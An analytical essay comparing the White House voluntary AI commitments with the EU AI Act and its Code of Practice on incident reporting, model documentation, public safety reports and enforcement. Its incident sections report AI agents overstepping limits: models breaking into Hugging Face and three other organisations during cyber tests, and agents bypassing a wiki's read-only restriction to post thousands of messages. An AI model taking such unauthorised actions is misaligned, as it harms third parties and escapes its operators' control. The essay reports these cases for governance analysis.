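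It is debatable whether this was a serious incident under Article 3(49). Nobody died, and Hugging Face repaired the affected systems, so any disruption was reversible. The best arguments that it qualified would be harm to property or, if the intruder had reached personal data, an infringement of data protection rules. The breach fits the Code's five-day category much better. OpenAI (2026) called it "an unprecedented cyber incident", which would make it hard to argue that the breach was not serious.

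OpenAI attributed the attack to two models, an internal research prototype and GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship at the time. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the prototype, but Sol was a commercial product. OpenAI had turned off some of Sol's safeguards for the test. This makes no difference under the Code, which defines a model to include versions with few or no safeguards.

The two sets of rules would have required very different things of OpenAI:

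| | Pledge 2 | Commitment 9 of the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives information | Other companies in a forum, and governments "as appropriate" | The AI Office and, as applicable, national authorities |
| When | No deadline | Within five days of learning of the model's involvement, then at least every four weeks |
| What it contains | Not specified | Seven items at first, then the root cause and related patterns |
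| Must OpenAI tell Hugging Face? | No | No |

The last row is surprising because Hugging Face most needed to know who had attacked it. But Hugging Face is not a member of the Frontier Model Forum, and Commitment 9 mentions victims only as part of what a company reports to the authorities. Other laws or contracts may have required OpenAI to tell Hugging Face.

The deadline depends on when OpenAI learned of its models' role. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the programmer Willison (2026) reconstructs the dates from a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference in August:

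- On 16 July, after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted the company to ask whether OpenAI itself was affected.
- On 19 July, OpenAI identified an attack on its own systems and linked it to its cybersecurity tests.
- On 20 July, it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials it had found during the investigation. Hugging Face had already cancelled them because of the break-in, and OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible.

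If the reporting period began on 20 July, the first report was due by 25 July. A strict regulator might start the period on 19 July and expect the report by 24 July, because the attack on OpenAI's own systems could also count as a serious cybersecurity breach. If OpenAI had filed on 25 July and the incident had remained unresolved, its next two updates would have been due by 22 August and 19 September.

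OpenAI seems to have met the first deadline, at least in substance. Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) quotes an unnamed Commission official saying that OpenAI and Anthropic both informed the Commission of their incidents "bilaterally before they become public". OpenAI published its account on 21 July, so by the official's account it would have informed the Commission within about a day of discovering its role.

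It is less clear whether the Commission received a proper report. The official said the companies would supply more information and that the Commission might need to follow up "more formally", which sounds more like a briefing than a completed template. Bot Mutiny, citing Euronews, reports that the two companies voluntarily disclosed documents, but that the AI Office later judged these insufficient and asked for more. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Office wanted to know, among other things, whether the breaches had affected EU-based organisations. A first report under the Code should identify the victims, so either that information was missing or the Commission wanted more detail.

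There is even less public evidence of what OpenAI did under pledge 2. Its 21 July statement, updated the following week, describes work with Hugging Face, outside security advisers and two evaluators, but does not mention the Frontier Model Forum. The attack would fit the Forum's "capabilities of concern" category, so OpenAI may well have told the other members privately.

OpenAI also published a technical report on the incident, which includes a plan for "centralizing and strengthening its incident response process". That is a sensible priority because the Code's deadline starts only when a company knows its model was involved. In this case, the victim announced the attack four days before OpenAI connected it to its model, and a company with worse monitoring would have even longer to report.

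### Other incidents in 2026

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during cybersecurity tests. The official's remark suggests Anthropic also told the Commission before it told the public. But outsiders can't check whether it met the five-day deadline without knowing when it discovered each breach. OpenAI's dates are available only because it chose to present them.

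An earlier case involving OpenAI became public in September. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) describes a report that thousands of the company's agents visited a German developers' wiki in May. The agents were allowed to read the site but not edit it. They got round the restriction and posted about 18,000 messages, apparently to collect tips for their task.

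This is a borderline case even under the Code. The agents bypassed a site's security, but it is hard to call 18,000 unwanted messages on a wiki a serious cybersecurity breach, let alone one of the harms in Article 3(49). A Commission spokesperson nevertheless said the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI, though the article does not give the report's date or legal basis. If OpenAI filed it under Commitment 9, the company was reading the category broadly, which would be a good sign. If it filed only after the story came out, the report shows much less about how well the reporting system works.

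### Earlier rules on reporting incidents

The G7's Hiroshima Process code of October 2023 came between the pledges and the Act. Action 4 of the code closely resembles pledge 2. It calls for sharing information on safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to circumvent safeguards, and for joining a mechanism that develops shared standards. The heading of Action 4 adds "reporting of incidents", which the American text lacks. Action 2 encourages companies to keep appropriate records of the incidents that others report to them.

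The G7 code adds little. It may have helped establish that developers of advanced models should report incidents, but it does not define an incident or set a deadline for reporting one, and companies share information with public authorities only "as appropriate".

The EU already had such rules for medical devices. Its 2017 regulation gives manufacturers 15 days to report most serious incidents, ten days for a death and two days for a serious threat to public health. Article 73 of the AI Act uses the same three periods for high-risk AI systems, with two days for disruption of critical infrastructure. The Code applies these periods to general-purpose models and adds the five-day category for cybersecurity, which is in neither law.

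The Code also starts the maximum reporting period on the day the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement, whereas Article 73 starts it on the day the provider becomes aware of the serious incident. The Code's rule suits general-purpose models, because a developer reads about many cyberattacks and can't report each one in case its model was responsible. But it also gives a company more time if it is slow to investigate. OpenAI knew about the Hugging Face attack on 16 July but didn't know about its own role until 20 July.

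The EU's 2022 directive on network security, known as NIS2, is a likely model for reporting in stages. As adopted, it requires essential and important organisations, such as energy suppliers and cloud providers, to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is normally due within a month of that notification. The Code's five-day deadline for reporting a cyberattack is longer than either of the first two NIS2 deadlines.

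The Commission has so far explained the older duty in more detail than the new one. In September 2025 it published draft guidance on Article 73, with a separate template and a consultation that ran until 7 November. AI CERTs, a vendor of AI certifications, reports that the Commission modelled its approach on existing cybersecurity and medical reporting, which is plausible because the laws set matching deadlines. The law firm A&O Shearman explains that, under the guidance, some companies that already report incidents under other EU rules need to report under Article 73 only if an incident infringes fundamental rights. One example is an AI system that manages a power supply and discriminates against poorer areas.

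Providers of general-purpose models cannot rely on that guidance directly, because the European Commission's (2025) draft expressly excludes the separate duty in Article 55(1)(c). The template for these providers shows what to write in a report, but it does not settle whether a break-in without further harm is a serious incident under the Act. Because the EU postponed the high-risk rules, these providers are likely to be the first to test its system for reporting AI incidents.

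## Documentation and public reporting

Under pledge 6, companies promise to publish a report on each major model, while most of the information that the Act and the Code require goes to regulators and business customers. Regulators receive far more information under the EU rules than anyone does under the pledge, but the public receives less about safety tests than the pledge promises.

### The public report in pledge 6

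In pledge 6, the companies promised to publish reports for "all new significant model public releases within scope". The White House text lists what the reports should include:

- the safety evaluations, including those for dangerous capabilities as far as it is responsible to disclose them;
- significant limitations in performance that affect which uses the model suits;
- the model's effects on societal risks such as fairness and bias;
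- the results of adversarial testing.

Pledge 1 also commits the companies to describing their red-teaming and safety procedures in these reports. Pledge 6 has an exception for dangerous details but none for trade secrets. There is little need for one, because the reports don't have to cover the model's architecture, training data or computing power.

The pledge sets no deadline, length or format for the report. The White House's introduction describes a duty to make products safe before releasing them, which includes publishing the test results. This suggests the report should be out by launch, but the introduction is not one of the commitments. A company could publish a few pages several weeks after launch and still argue it had kept the pledge.

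### Documentation for authorities and business customers

Article 53(1)(a) of the EU AI Act requires every provider to draw up technical documentation. Under Annex XI, this must include the model's architecture, number of parameters, main design choices, training data, training compute and energy consumption. Providers of models with systemic risk must also include their evaluation methods and results.

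A provider can keep all this in its own files until an authority asks for it. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers. He reports that companies with systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55.

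The EU AI Act's *Annex XII* sets out a shorter list of information for companies that build products on a model. It covers the model's intended tasks, the size of the inputs it accepts, the tools needed to integrate it and the kinds of data used to train it, but not evaluation results or adversarial testing. Article 53(1)(b) does require enough information for these companies to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, but the provider may protect its trade secrets. A firm that builds a tool for doctors might therefore learn more about a model's medical mistakes from a good public report than from the minimum documentation.

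*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani) combines the two annexes in one Model Documentation Form, which marks each item as intended for the AI Office, national authorities or companies building on the model. Signatories have to record all the information the form lists but can use a different layout.

The form often gives different readers the same fact at different levels of precision. For the follower, the invented model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens, the entries would be:

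| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 2.0 × 10^11 | 100–500 billion | 100–500 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.0 × 10^13 | 1 × 10^13 | — |
| Training compute, in operations | 1.2 × 10^25 | 10^25 | — |
| Categories of data source | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first row arguably gives business customers less than the Act requires, since Annex XII calls for the "number of parameters" and the form gives them only a range. The Commission and the AI Board nevertheless approved the Code as adequate.

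Many of the written answers are short, with a recommended length of 20 words on the architecture and 400 on the training process, so the form is closer to a data sheet than a scientific paper. Signatories keep each version of the completed form until ten years after the model's release.

Business customers should receive their part of the documentation without asking, and can request any other information they need to understand the model or comply with the Act. The signatory normally has 14 days to answer. National authorities must request information through the AI Office, which must state the legal basis and purpose of each request and ask only for what is strictly necessary. The chapter only encourages signatories to consider whether they can disclose some of the information to the public.

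### The Model Report

The form contains little information about danger. For models with systemic risk, that information goes into the Model Report, which Commitment 7 of the Code requires signatories to send to the AI Office without being asked. The European Commission text specifies the report's contents in detail.

**The model and its intended behaviour.** The signatory describes how it trained the model, how people use the model, and whether the model helps to develop or supervise other models. It also provides the principles the model should follow, the topics the model should refuse to discuss, and the system prompt (the instructions the model receives before a conversation starts).

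A signatory that decides to go ahead must justify in detail why it considers the risks acceptable, including its safety margins. It must also list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. For example, if a company's case for release depends on a filter that blocks biological questions, one such condition might be that someone finds a reliable way round it. The signatory must also explain how it made the decision and whether outside evaluators influenced it.

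The report contains all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, along with the method, the scoring and any comparison with human performance. It compares the risks the model poses when safeguards are in place with those it poses when testers have drawn out its full abilities. It also includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

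The samples let the AI Office check what a score means. A model that fails 60% of the tasks in a hacking test may lack the skill, but it may also have refused the tasks or run out of time, and the transcripts can show which. However, five transcripts are too few to reveal unusual behaviour reliably. If a model does something alarming in one run out of ten, five random samples have about a 41% chance (1 − 0.9^5) of including such a run. Raising that chance to 95% would take 29 samples. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and a signatory must include any run that materially informs the understanding of a risk, even if it was not randomly selected.

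The signatory attaches any available reports by independent evaluators and security reviewers, as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. The evaluators still decide whether to publish their findings.

The signatory outlines the techniques and assets it plans to use to develop the model over the next six months, how future versions may differ, and which new safeguards it plans to add. It also reports developments that could change the risks more widely, such as a much more efficient architecture or a chain of thought that is harder for people to read. The Framework, which the AI Office also receives, includes the signatory's estimates of when its models will reach the next risk tier.

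Signatories must give the AI Office the report by the day the model goes on the market, redacting only what national security law requires. If the AI Office considers a signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory may deliver the report up to 15 business days late. It must then send an interim report without delay, giving its reasons for going ahead and any wider changes in risk. If the company behind the record-setting model released it in the EU on Monday 1 March 2027 and used this option, the full report, with the evidence behind the decision, would be due by 22 March, three weeks after release.

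Signatories update the report when something materially undermines their justification, and at least every six months for their most capable models. They can skip a six-monthly update if the model hasn't changed, will be replaced by a more capable one within a month, or qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" for every identified risk. If a signatory deliberately changes a model in a way that requires an update, it must finish the new assessment and update the report before releasing the change.

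Under Commitment 10, signatories must keep further records for at least ten years, and the AI Office can request them. The records include a detailed description of the architecture, the evaluations and the safeguards. Signatories must also keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments, though they can wait for a request before compiling this information.

### What signatories have to publish

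Measure 10.2 requires a signatory to publish summaries of its Framework and Model Reports "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The summary of a Model Report includes high-level descriptions of the assessment results and the safeguards. The signatory removes anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

It is hard to decide when publication is "necessary". A company could argue that the AI Office already has the full report and can assess the risk without the public's help. But the Code also relies on outside researchers to find flaws after release, and they work better if they know what the company has already tested. The Code's rule of interpretation favours readings that reduce systemic risk, which supports publication. However, the signatory makes the first judgement, and someone outside the AI Office would struggle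 to show that a missing summary was necessary without seeing the full report.

| Who receives information | Pledge 6 | The Act | The Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | Safety evaluations, limitations, societal effects and red-teaming results | Summary of training content | Summaries of the Framework and Model Report, where necessary |
| Companies building on the model | The public report | Annex XII information | Their items on the form, and answers within 14 days |
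| AI Office | The public report | Annex XI documentation, on request | Framework, full Model Report and further records |
| National authorities | The public report | Annex XI documentation, on request | Their items on the form, through the AI Office |

The voluntary pledge therefore calls for more public disclosure of safety tests than the binding law. The Act requires none, and the Code requires only a summary, under a condition that the company itself judges to be met or not. However, pledge 6 would not give a government the test transcripts, the reasons for a release decision or the company's plans for its next model.

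### The argument over confidentiality

Some of the information in a Model Report would be dangerous to publish. For example, a full account of how testers got a model to help with a pathogen would also show others how to do it. Pledge 6 also recognises this problem.

Few companies would publish details of a new architecture or their next six months of work, because competitors could use them. Article 78 of the Act requires the authorities to keep such information confidential, which makes it more reasonable to demand it. Public reports can also expose a company to criticism and lawsuits, so its lawyers have a reason to make them vague. A confidential report may be more candid if the company believes the AI Office won't use every admission against it.

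The case against confidentiality starts from the premise that safety assessments involve judgement as well as measurement. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, points out that a developer has to decide what "safe" means, when an evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing. She argues that providers don't have to disclose these decisions as decisions, and she proposes a public taxonomy that would make them visible without prescribing how providers should decide. Her argument slightly understates what the Code requires, since signatories have to explain their release decisions in the Model Report. But only the AI Office sees the explanation, and providers that haven't signed don't have to provide one in that form.

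The AI Office may also find the reports hard to use. According to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, developers use different methods, baselines and formats, which makes their biological evaluations difficult to compare. Outside scientists could help compare them if they could see the results. The experts who drafted the Safety and Security chapter wanted the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff.

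Some developers have argued for openness. When Anthropic explained its decision to sign the Code, it called for "public visibility into AI safety and transparency practices", along with enough freedom for companies to move quickly.

Companies have strong reasons to keep the attack methods, architectures and future plans in a Model Report secret. Their reasons are weak for withholding facts such as which risk tier a model reached, who tested it and for how long, and what persuaded the company to release it. A published summary could include all of these facts with little harm to security or competition. Measure 10.2 allows such a summary but does not clearly require it.

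### Copyright, training content and energy

Three of the Act's duties have no counterpart in the pledges, and all three originated in Europe. The European Parliament's negotiating position of 14 June 2023, five weeks before the White House announcement, already included requirements for a public summary of copyrighted training data and for the energy use of what it called foundation models.

The copyright policy in Article 53(1)(c) builds on Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive, which lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for data mining unless the rightholder has expressly reserved this use. The European Commission text mentions "state-of-the-art technologies" for finding these reservations. For example, a provider's web crawler has to recognise a newspaper's machine-readable opt-out and not copy the articles. US law has no equivalent system of reservations, and the companies were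 defending their use of copyrighted works as fair use in American courts. This may help explain why the voluntary White House commitments don't cover the subject.

The summary of training content helps rightholders find out whether a developer has used their work. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes its purpose as making training data transparent and helping people exercise their rights, especially over copyright and personal data. In the Commission's template, developers give general information about the model and its data, then list their data sources. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, developers that take data from the internet have to list the websites that supplied the most.

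A newspaper that finds its site on the list can ask whether the company respected its opt-out, but a novelist probably can't tell from the summary whether the company used a particular book. The lack of detail is partly deliberate. Recital 107, which the European Commission quotes in its notice on the template, calls for a summary that is "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the level of detail varies with the data source to protect trade secrets.

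Energy use appears only in the documentation for authorities, so the public and business customers have no right to it. Providers use the form to report the energy used in training, in megawatt-hours, and can estimate it from the computing resources if they don't know the figure. At the speed the Commission assumes for an H100 chip, the follower's 1.2 × 10^25 operations would take about 6.7 million chip-hours. At roughly 700 watts per chip, that is about 4,700 megawatt-hours, not counting cooling and other equipment.

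Providers report on the form only the computation needed for a sample task, not the energy consumed when people use the model, because actual consumption also depends on the hardware. A provider may answer "N/A" for training energy if a supplier of chips or computing services won't share critical information, but it must say what is missing. The reporting duty fits the law's stated aims, which include environmental protection. It gives regulators figures to compare but doesn't limit consumption.

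### Late and missing safety reports

The best-known dispute over a late safety report concerns Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. PauseAI's *Open Letter Background Information*, published by a group that campaigns against the race to build advanced AI, dates the release to 25 March 2025, when anyone could start using the model for free. Google published no safety information with it. On 3 April, Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that there was no model card because the company considered the release "experimental". (A model card, or system card, is a report on a model's abilities, limits and tests.)

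Google had described the model as ahead on common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Nolan and Kahn (2025) concluded in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that pledge 6 almost certainly covered the model. They also cited two later promises, the G7 code and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Google signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. A Google spokesperson told them that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming".

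The six-page model card appeared on 16 April. According to PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, it didn't mention external testing. Google added a reference to "third party external testers" on 28 April but didn't name them. A longer report followed in late June. Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* that 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter in August accusing the company of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments and that the UK's AI Security Institute had been among the testers of Gemini 2.5.

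The "experimental" label is a poor defence against the charge that Google broke pledge 6, because a free model open to everyone is a public release on any ordinary reading. The delay is harder to call a breach, because the pledge set no deadline. Critics have a better argument about the content of the first model card, which one governance expert called "meager", since the companies had promised the results of adversarial testing.

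The EU's duties did not yet apply in March 2025. If Google released the same model for the first time today, as a signatory of the Code, it would have to give the AI Office a Model Report on the day of release, or within 15 business days if it used the extension. Labelling the model experimental would probably make no difference, because placing a model on the market includes supplying it for free. Google published the actual model card on the sixteenth business day. The Code would have set a deadline, which the pledge lacks, but the lawmakers could not have read the Model Report.

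Like Google, OpenAI and Meta drew criticism that year. OpenAI released its Deep Research tool several weeks before the system card, and researchers criticised Meta's card for Llama 4 as short and lacking in detail. OpenAI also decided not to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". Nolan reports that the company explained that its reasoning models did better on many benchmarks. The decision is consistent with the frontier clause in the July pledge, but a model wouldn't fall outside the Act's upper tier merely because its developer had a better one.

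After the missing report on Gemini, Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Nolan and Kahn that lawmakers would have to "develop and enforce clear transparency requirements". California has since done so for public disclosure with its Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026 and requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them.

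OpenAI published its framework for California's AI safety law in May. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, a watchdog, accused the company in September of breaking the law at least three times. The framework describes risk tiers for a model's abilities, but the system cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra didn't assign either model a tier. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project says doesn't cover loss of control.

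OpenAI has a possible defence in its new *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for the Californian law and the Code, which says the company uses the tiers "where appropriate and practicable". But it is hard to see why a cyber tier would have been impracticable for GPT-6 Astra when the company had already rated the model "Critical" on its other scale. OpenAI may also have assigned tiers without publishing them. Its Model Report to the AI Office should explain how the model compares with the tiers, so the Commission may know whether OpenAI assigned any, even though the watchdog does not.

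### What companies publish now

OpenAI (2026) released the governance framework on 28 May, which also serves as the public summary of the company's Framework under the Code. It gives three tiers each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control, but none for harmful manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory". The Code requires tiers for all four risks, so outsiders can see a possible gap in compliance, although the unpublished version may be more complete.

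OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) lists other materials the company makes available, including system cards for major releases, a description of how its models should behave, and model documentation for customers. Anthropic maintains two frameworks, one for SB 53 and other regulations and a voluntary one for the practices it considers best. This separation lets a company promise more than the law requires without making every promise a legal duty, but readers have to check which framework the company is following when it reports on a new model.

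Public reporting is much rarer among Chinese developers, none of which made the White House pledges. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 models, only nine of which had results available by launch (China Economic Review, *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, 2026). The companies may have run tests privately, and a count that goes back to 2021 probably includes many models too weak to need a detailed report. The Act doesn't require these companies to publish any safety results, even if they offer their models in the EU.

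## What happens when a company does not comply

The White House text sets out no consequences for a missing safety report or any other broken pledge. Under the Act, the Commission can demand documents from a provider, test its model, take the model off the European market and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. It has had these powers since August 2026 but, as far as the public record shows, has only used the power to demand documents.

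### Pledges without a monitor

The pledges set no penalty and put no one in charge of checking compliance. Apart from the public reports in pledge 6, they don't require companies to show that they have complied. When the Biden administration announced the pledges, it promised to "remind these companies of their responsibilities", and a government can do little more to enforce a voluntary text.

American consumer law provides one indirect way to enforce the White House commitments. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, which might include a company that advertises its red-teaming pledge but never tests anything. But the agency would have difficulty proving a breach because the commitments set no standard for testing.

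The most thorough check so far is an academic paper, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which scored all 16 companies on the eight pledges. It divided the text of the pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. It counted only evidence that the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, excluding leaks and press reports.

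Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. That is a lot of disagreement for yes-or-no questions, and the researchers put much of it down to the vague wording of the pledges. (One of them, Rishi Bommasani, also co-wrote the Transparency chapter of the EU's Code. The paper describes the two projects as unrelated.)

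The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had joined only five months before the cut-off. The seven original companies averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined in September 2023. The researchers suspect that the original companies scored higher because the pledges suited their business better.

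| Pledge | Average score | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | 35% | Only Anthropic and OpenAI showed that they had tested for every listed risk |
| 2. Information sharing | 53% | All 16 had joined a forum, but only Anthropic and OpenAI showed that they shared non-public information with the government |
| 3. Protecting weights | 17% | 11 companies scored zero |
| 4. Rewards for outsiders | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
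| 5. Watermarking | 92% | Companies that make no sound or images could get full marks |
| 6. Public reports | 64% | All 16 described their models' capabilities, but only five published safety evaluations |
| 7. Societal risks | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they empowered their trust and safety teams |
| 8. Society's challenges | 35% | No company showed that it helped citizens understand AI |

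For the protection of model weights, the paper gives a figure of 17% in the abstract but 23% in the detailed results. The difference is entirely due to Palantir, which has full marks in the detailed results but is counted in the text among the 11 companies with none. The lower figure fits the rest of the paper, which also states that no company got full marks on this pledge.

### What the scores measure

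The study's main limitation is that it measures what companies disclosed, not what they did. A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, and the companies had promised to publish evidence only under pledge 6. A company may also have a good reason not to disclose how it protects its weights. The 17% therefore doesn't mean that 11 companies left their weights unprotected.

Red-teaming scores can be a poor guide to a company's conduct because they depend on what it discloses. Cohere got a point for external red-teaming but none for internal red-teaming. Since it hired outsiders to attack its model, it probably also ran tests with its own staff but didn't write about them.

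The scores can also be too generous, since Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because of its work with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse.

A low score also does not prove that a company broke its pledge. The researchers scored each company's flagship model at the end of 2024, but both versions of the pledges cover only models more powerful than some earlier standard. A company that had released nothing better since it signed might not have been required to do any red-teaming.

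The result for public reports is the most informative, because that commitment was a promise to publish. But the 64% makes the companies look better than they should, because every company described what its model could do, which it would do anyway to sell the product. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had published safety evaluations, the part of the report that customers are least likely to ask for.

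An earlier review, described by Wang and colleagues, reached broadly similar conclusions by a different method. In 2024, a journalist at *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original companies what they had done to meet their commitments, and six replied. She found progress on red-teaming and watermarks, but less on information sharing and public reporting.

### The pledges under a new administration

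President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025. The pledges were not part of that order, and Wang and colleagues note that its repeal did not undo them. Because the companies made the pledges themselves, a president can't cancel them, though he can stop asking whether the companies keep them. In March 2025 the Midas Project noticed that Anthropic had removed the pledges from its transparency website. Anthropic replied that it remained committed to them.

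The Trump administration's own voluntary accord of September 2026 overlaps with pledge 1 but leaves most of the other pledges untouched.

The pledges might have expired, because the clause that ends them once regulations cover "substantially the same issues" doesn't require those regulations to be American. A company could argue that the EU AI Act met this condition on 2 August 2025, when its duties for general-purpose models began to apply. EU law already requires the company to test its models, protect them from theft and document them, and the clause exists to keep companies from being bound by both a promise and a law on the same issues.

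That argument has two weaknesses. The issues are not substantially the same, since Chapter V has no rule on bounties or public reports on safety tests, and nothing like pledges 7 and 8. The clause also refers to the commitments as a whole, so a company can't easily claim that pledge 3 has lapsed while the others continue.

The Act also binds a company only if it places a model on the EU market. If the pledges had expired because of the Act, a company that released a model only in the United States would be bound by neither, and the White House can hardly have intended that.

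The EU rules probably haven't ended the pledges, but no court or agency is responsible for deciding whether they have, and the clause records only what the companies "intend". A company that considers its pledges expired can stop following them and face criticism at worst.

### What the Commission can do

Only the Commission can enforce the duties in Chapter V, and the AI Office does the work for it. The European Commission summarises the Office's powers as evaluating models, requesting information and measures, and applying sanctions. The Act sets them out in four articles:

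1. Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information from a provider.
2. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model if the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or if it is investigating a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and demand access through a software interface or to the source code.
3. Article 93 lets it call on a provider to comply, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
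4. Article 101 lets it fine a provider that breaks the rules intentionally or through negligence.

The Commission can fine a provider for giving incomplete or misleading answers, refusing access to its model or ignoring a measure, as well as for breaking the underlying duty. Refusing a request for information is enough by itself to incur a fine, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). In practice, the Commission would probably give a company that does not reply a second chance, since Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes a procedure in which the Commission repeats the request before imposing a fine.

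The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. The EUR 15 million maximum therefore applies to companies with a turnover below EUR 500 million. If the start-up in the earlier example had a turnover of EUR 100 million, its maximum fine would be 15% of turnover. A company with a turnover of EUR 20 billion could be fined up to EUR 600 million, or 3%. The maximum can be a much larger share of turnover for a small company, though the Commission has to keep each fine proportionate to the breach.

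For a large developer, losing access to the EU market could cost more than any fine. That threat works well when the model runs on the company's own servers, because the company can switch off European access. It is much weaker when the model's weights are public, since the provider can stop distributing the file but can't delete the copies that other people have downloaded.

If a provider offers during talks with the AI Office to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission also has the milder option of making the offer binding and closing the matter. The provider avoids a finding against it, and the Commission gets an enforceable promise without having to prove a breach.

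The EU's simplification package, the Digital Omnibus, did not weaken the duties behind these powers or delay their start.

### What signing the Code changes

Signing the Code leaves a provider's legal duties unchanged but makes it easier to prove compliance. The European Commission promises signatories a lighter administrative burden, and more legal certainty and trust than they would get by proving compliance in other ways. Signatories also sit on a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the Code consistently.

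Under its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission supervises signatories mainly by checking whether they follow the Code. A provider that hasn't signed has to explain how its own measures satisfy the Act, for instance with a gap analysis that compares them with the Code's. It should also expect more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office knows less about how the company works.

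The Code influences even companies that don't sign it. They can use different methods, but they have to defend them to the AI Office, which has already approved the Code as adequate. A company whose security would stop only an individual hacker will struggle to explain why that is enough when the Code requires security that would stop at least a team of ten professionals.

Breaking the Code does not automatically breach the Act. Suppose a company has signed the Code but releases its model without outside testing, and neither of the Code's exceptions applies. It has broken its commitment and can no longer use the Code as proof that it complies with the Act on that issue. However, it can be fined only if it breached the Act, which allows internal testing where appropriate, so it could still try to show that its own tests were good enough.

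Signing the Code can also reduce a fine, because Article 101 requires the Commission to consider commitments made under a code of practice when it sets the amount. The article doesn't specify the size of the reduction. A company that signed the Code and then ignored it would presumably get little credit.

### Who signed

The Commission's list has 21 full signatories:

- the large American developers Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI;
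- other developers and software companies: AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Mistral AI, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER.

None of the leading Chinese developers has signed the EU's Code of Practice. Most of the smaller signatories have probably never trained a model using close to 10^25 operations, so the Safety and Security chapter has little practical effect on them.

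xAI has signed only that chapter. When it announced its decision in July 2025, it said it supported AI safety but considered other parts of the Act and the Code harmful to innovation, and the copyright provisions an overreach.

Meta refused to sign the Code and is still not among the signatories. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The second complaint has some basis, because the Code requires outside evaluators where the Act leaves the choice open, and its five-day deadline covers cyberattacks that may not be serious incidents under the Act. But a voluntary code can go further than the law because companies are free not to sign it.

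Kaplan's point about uncertainty is less convincing, because a company that stays outside the Code has to guess what the Commission will accept, which is usually more uncertain than following an approved text. Meta may instead have worried that signing a detailed code would give the regulator many specific promises to check, leaving less room for argument than if the company used its own methods.

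### The staff behind the powers

The Commission has few of the people it needs to read a Model Report critically. Before enforcement began, its executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, told the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the AI safety unit. Most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gives a slightly lower figure of 36 for the unit responsible for the new powers.

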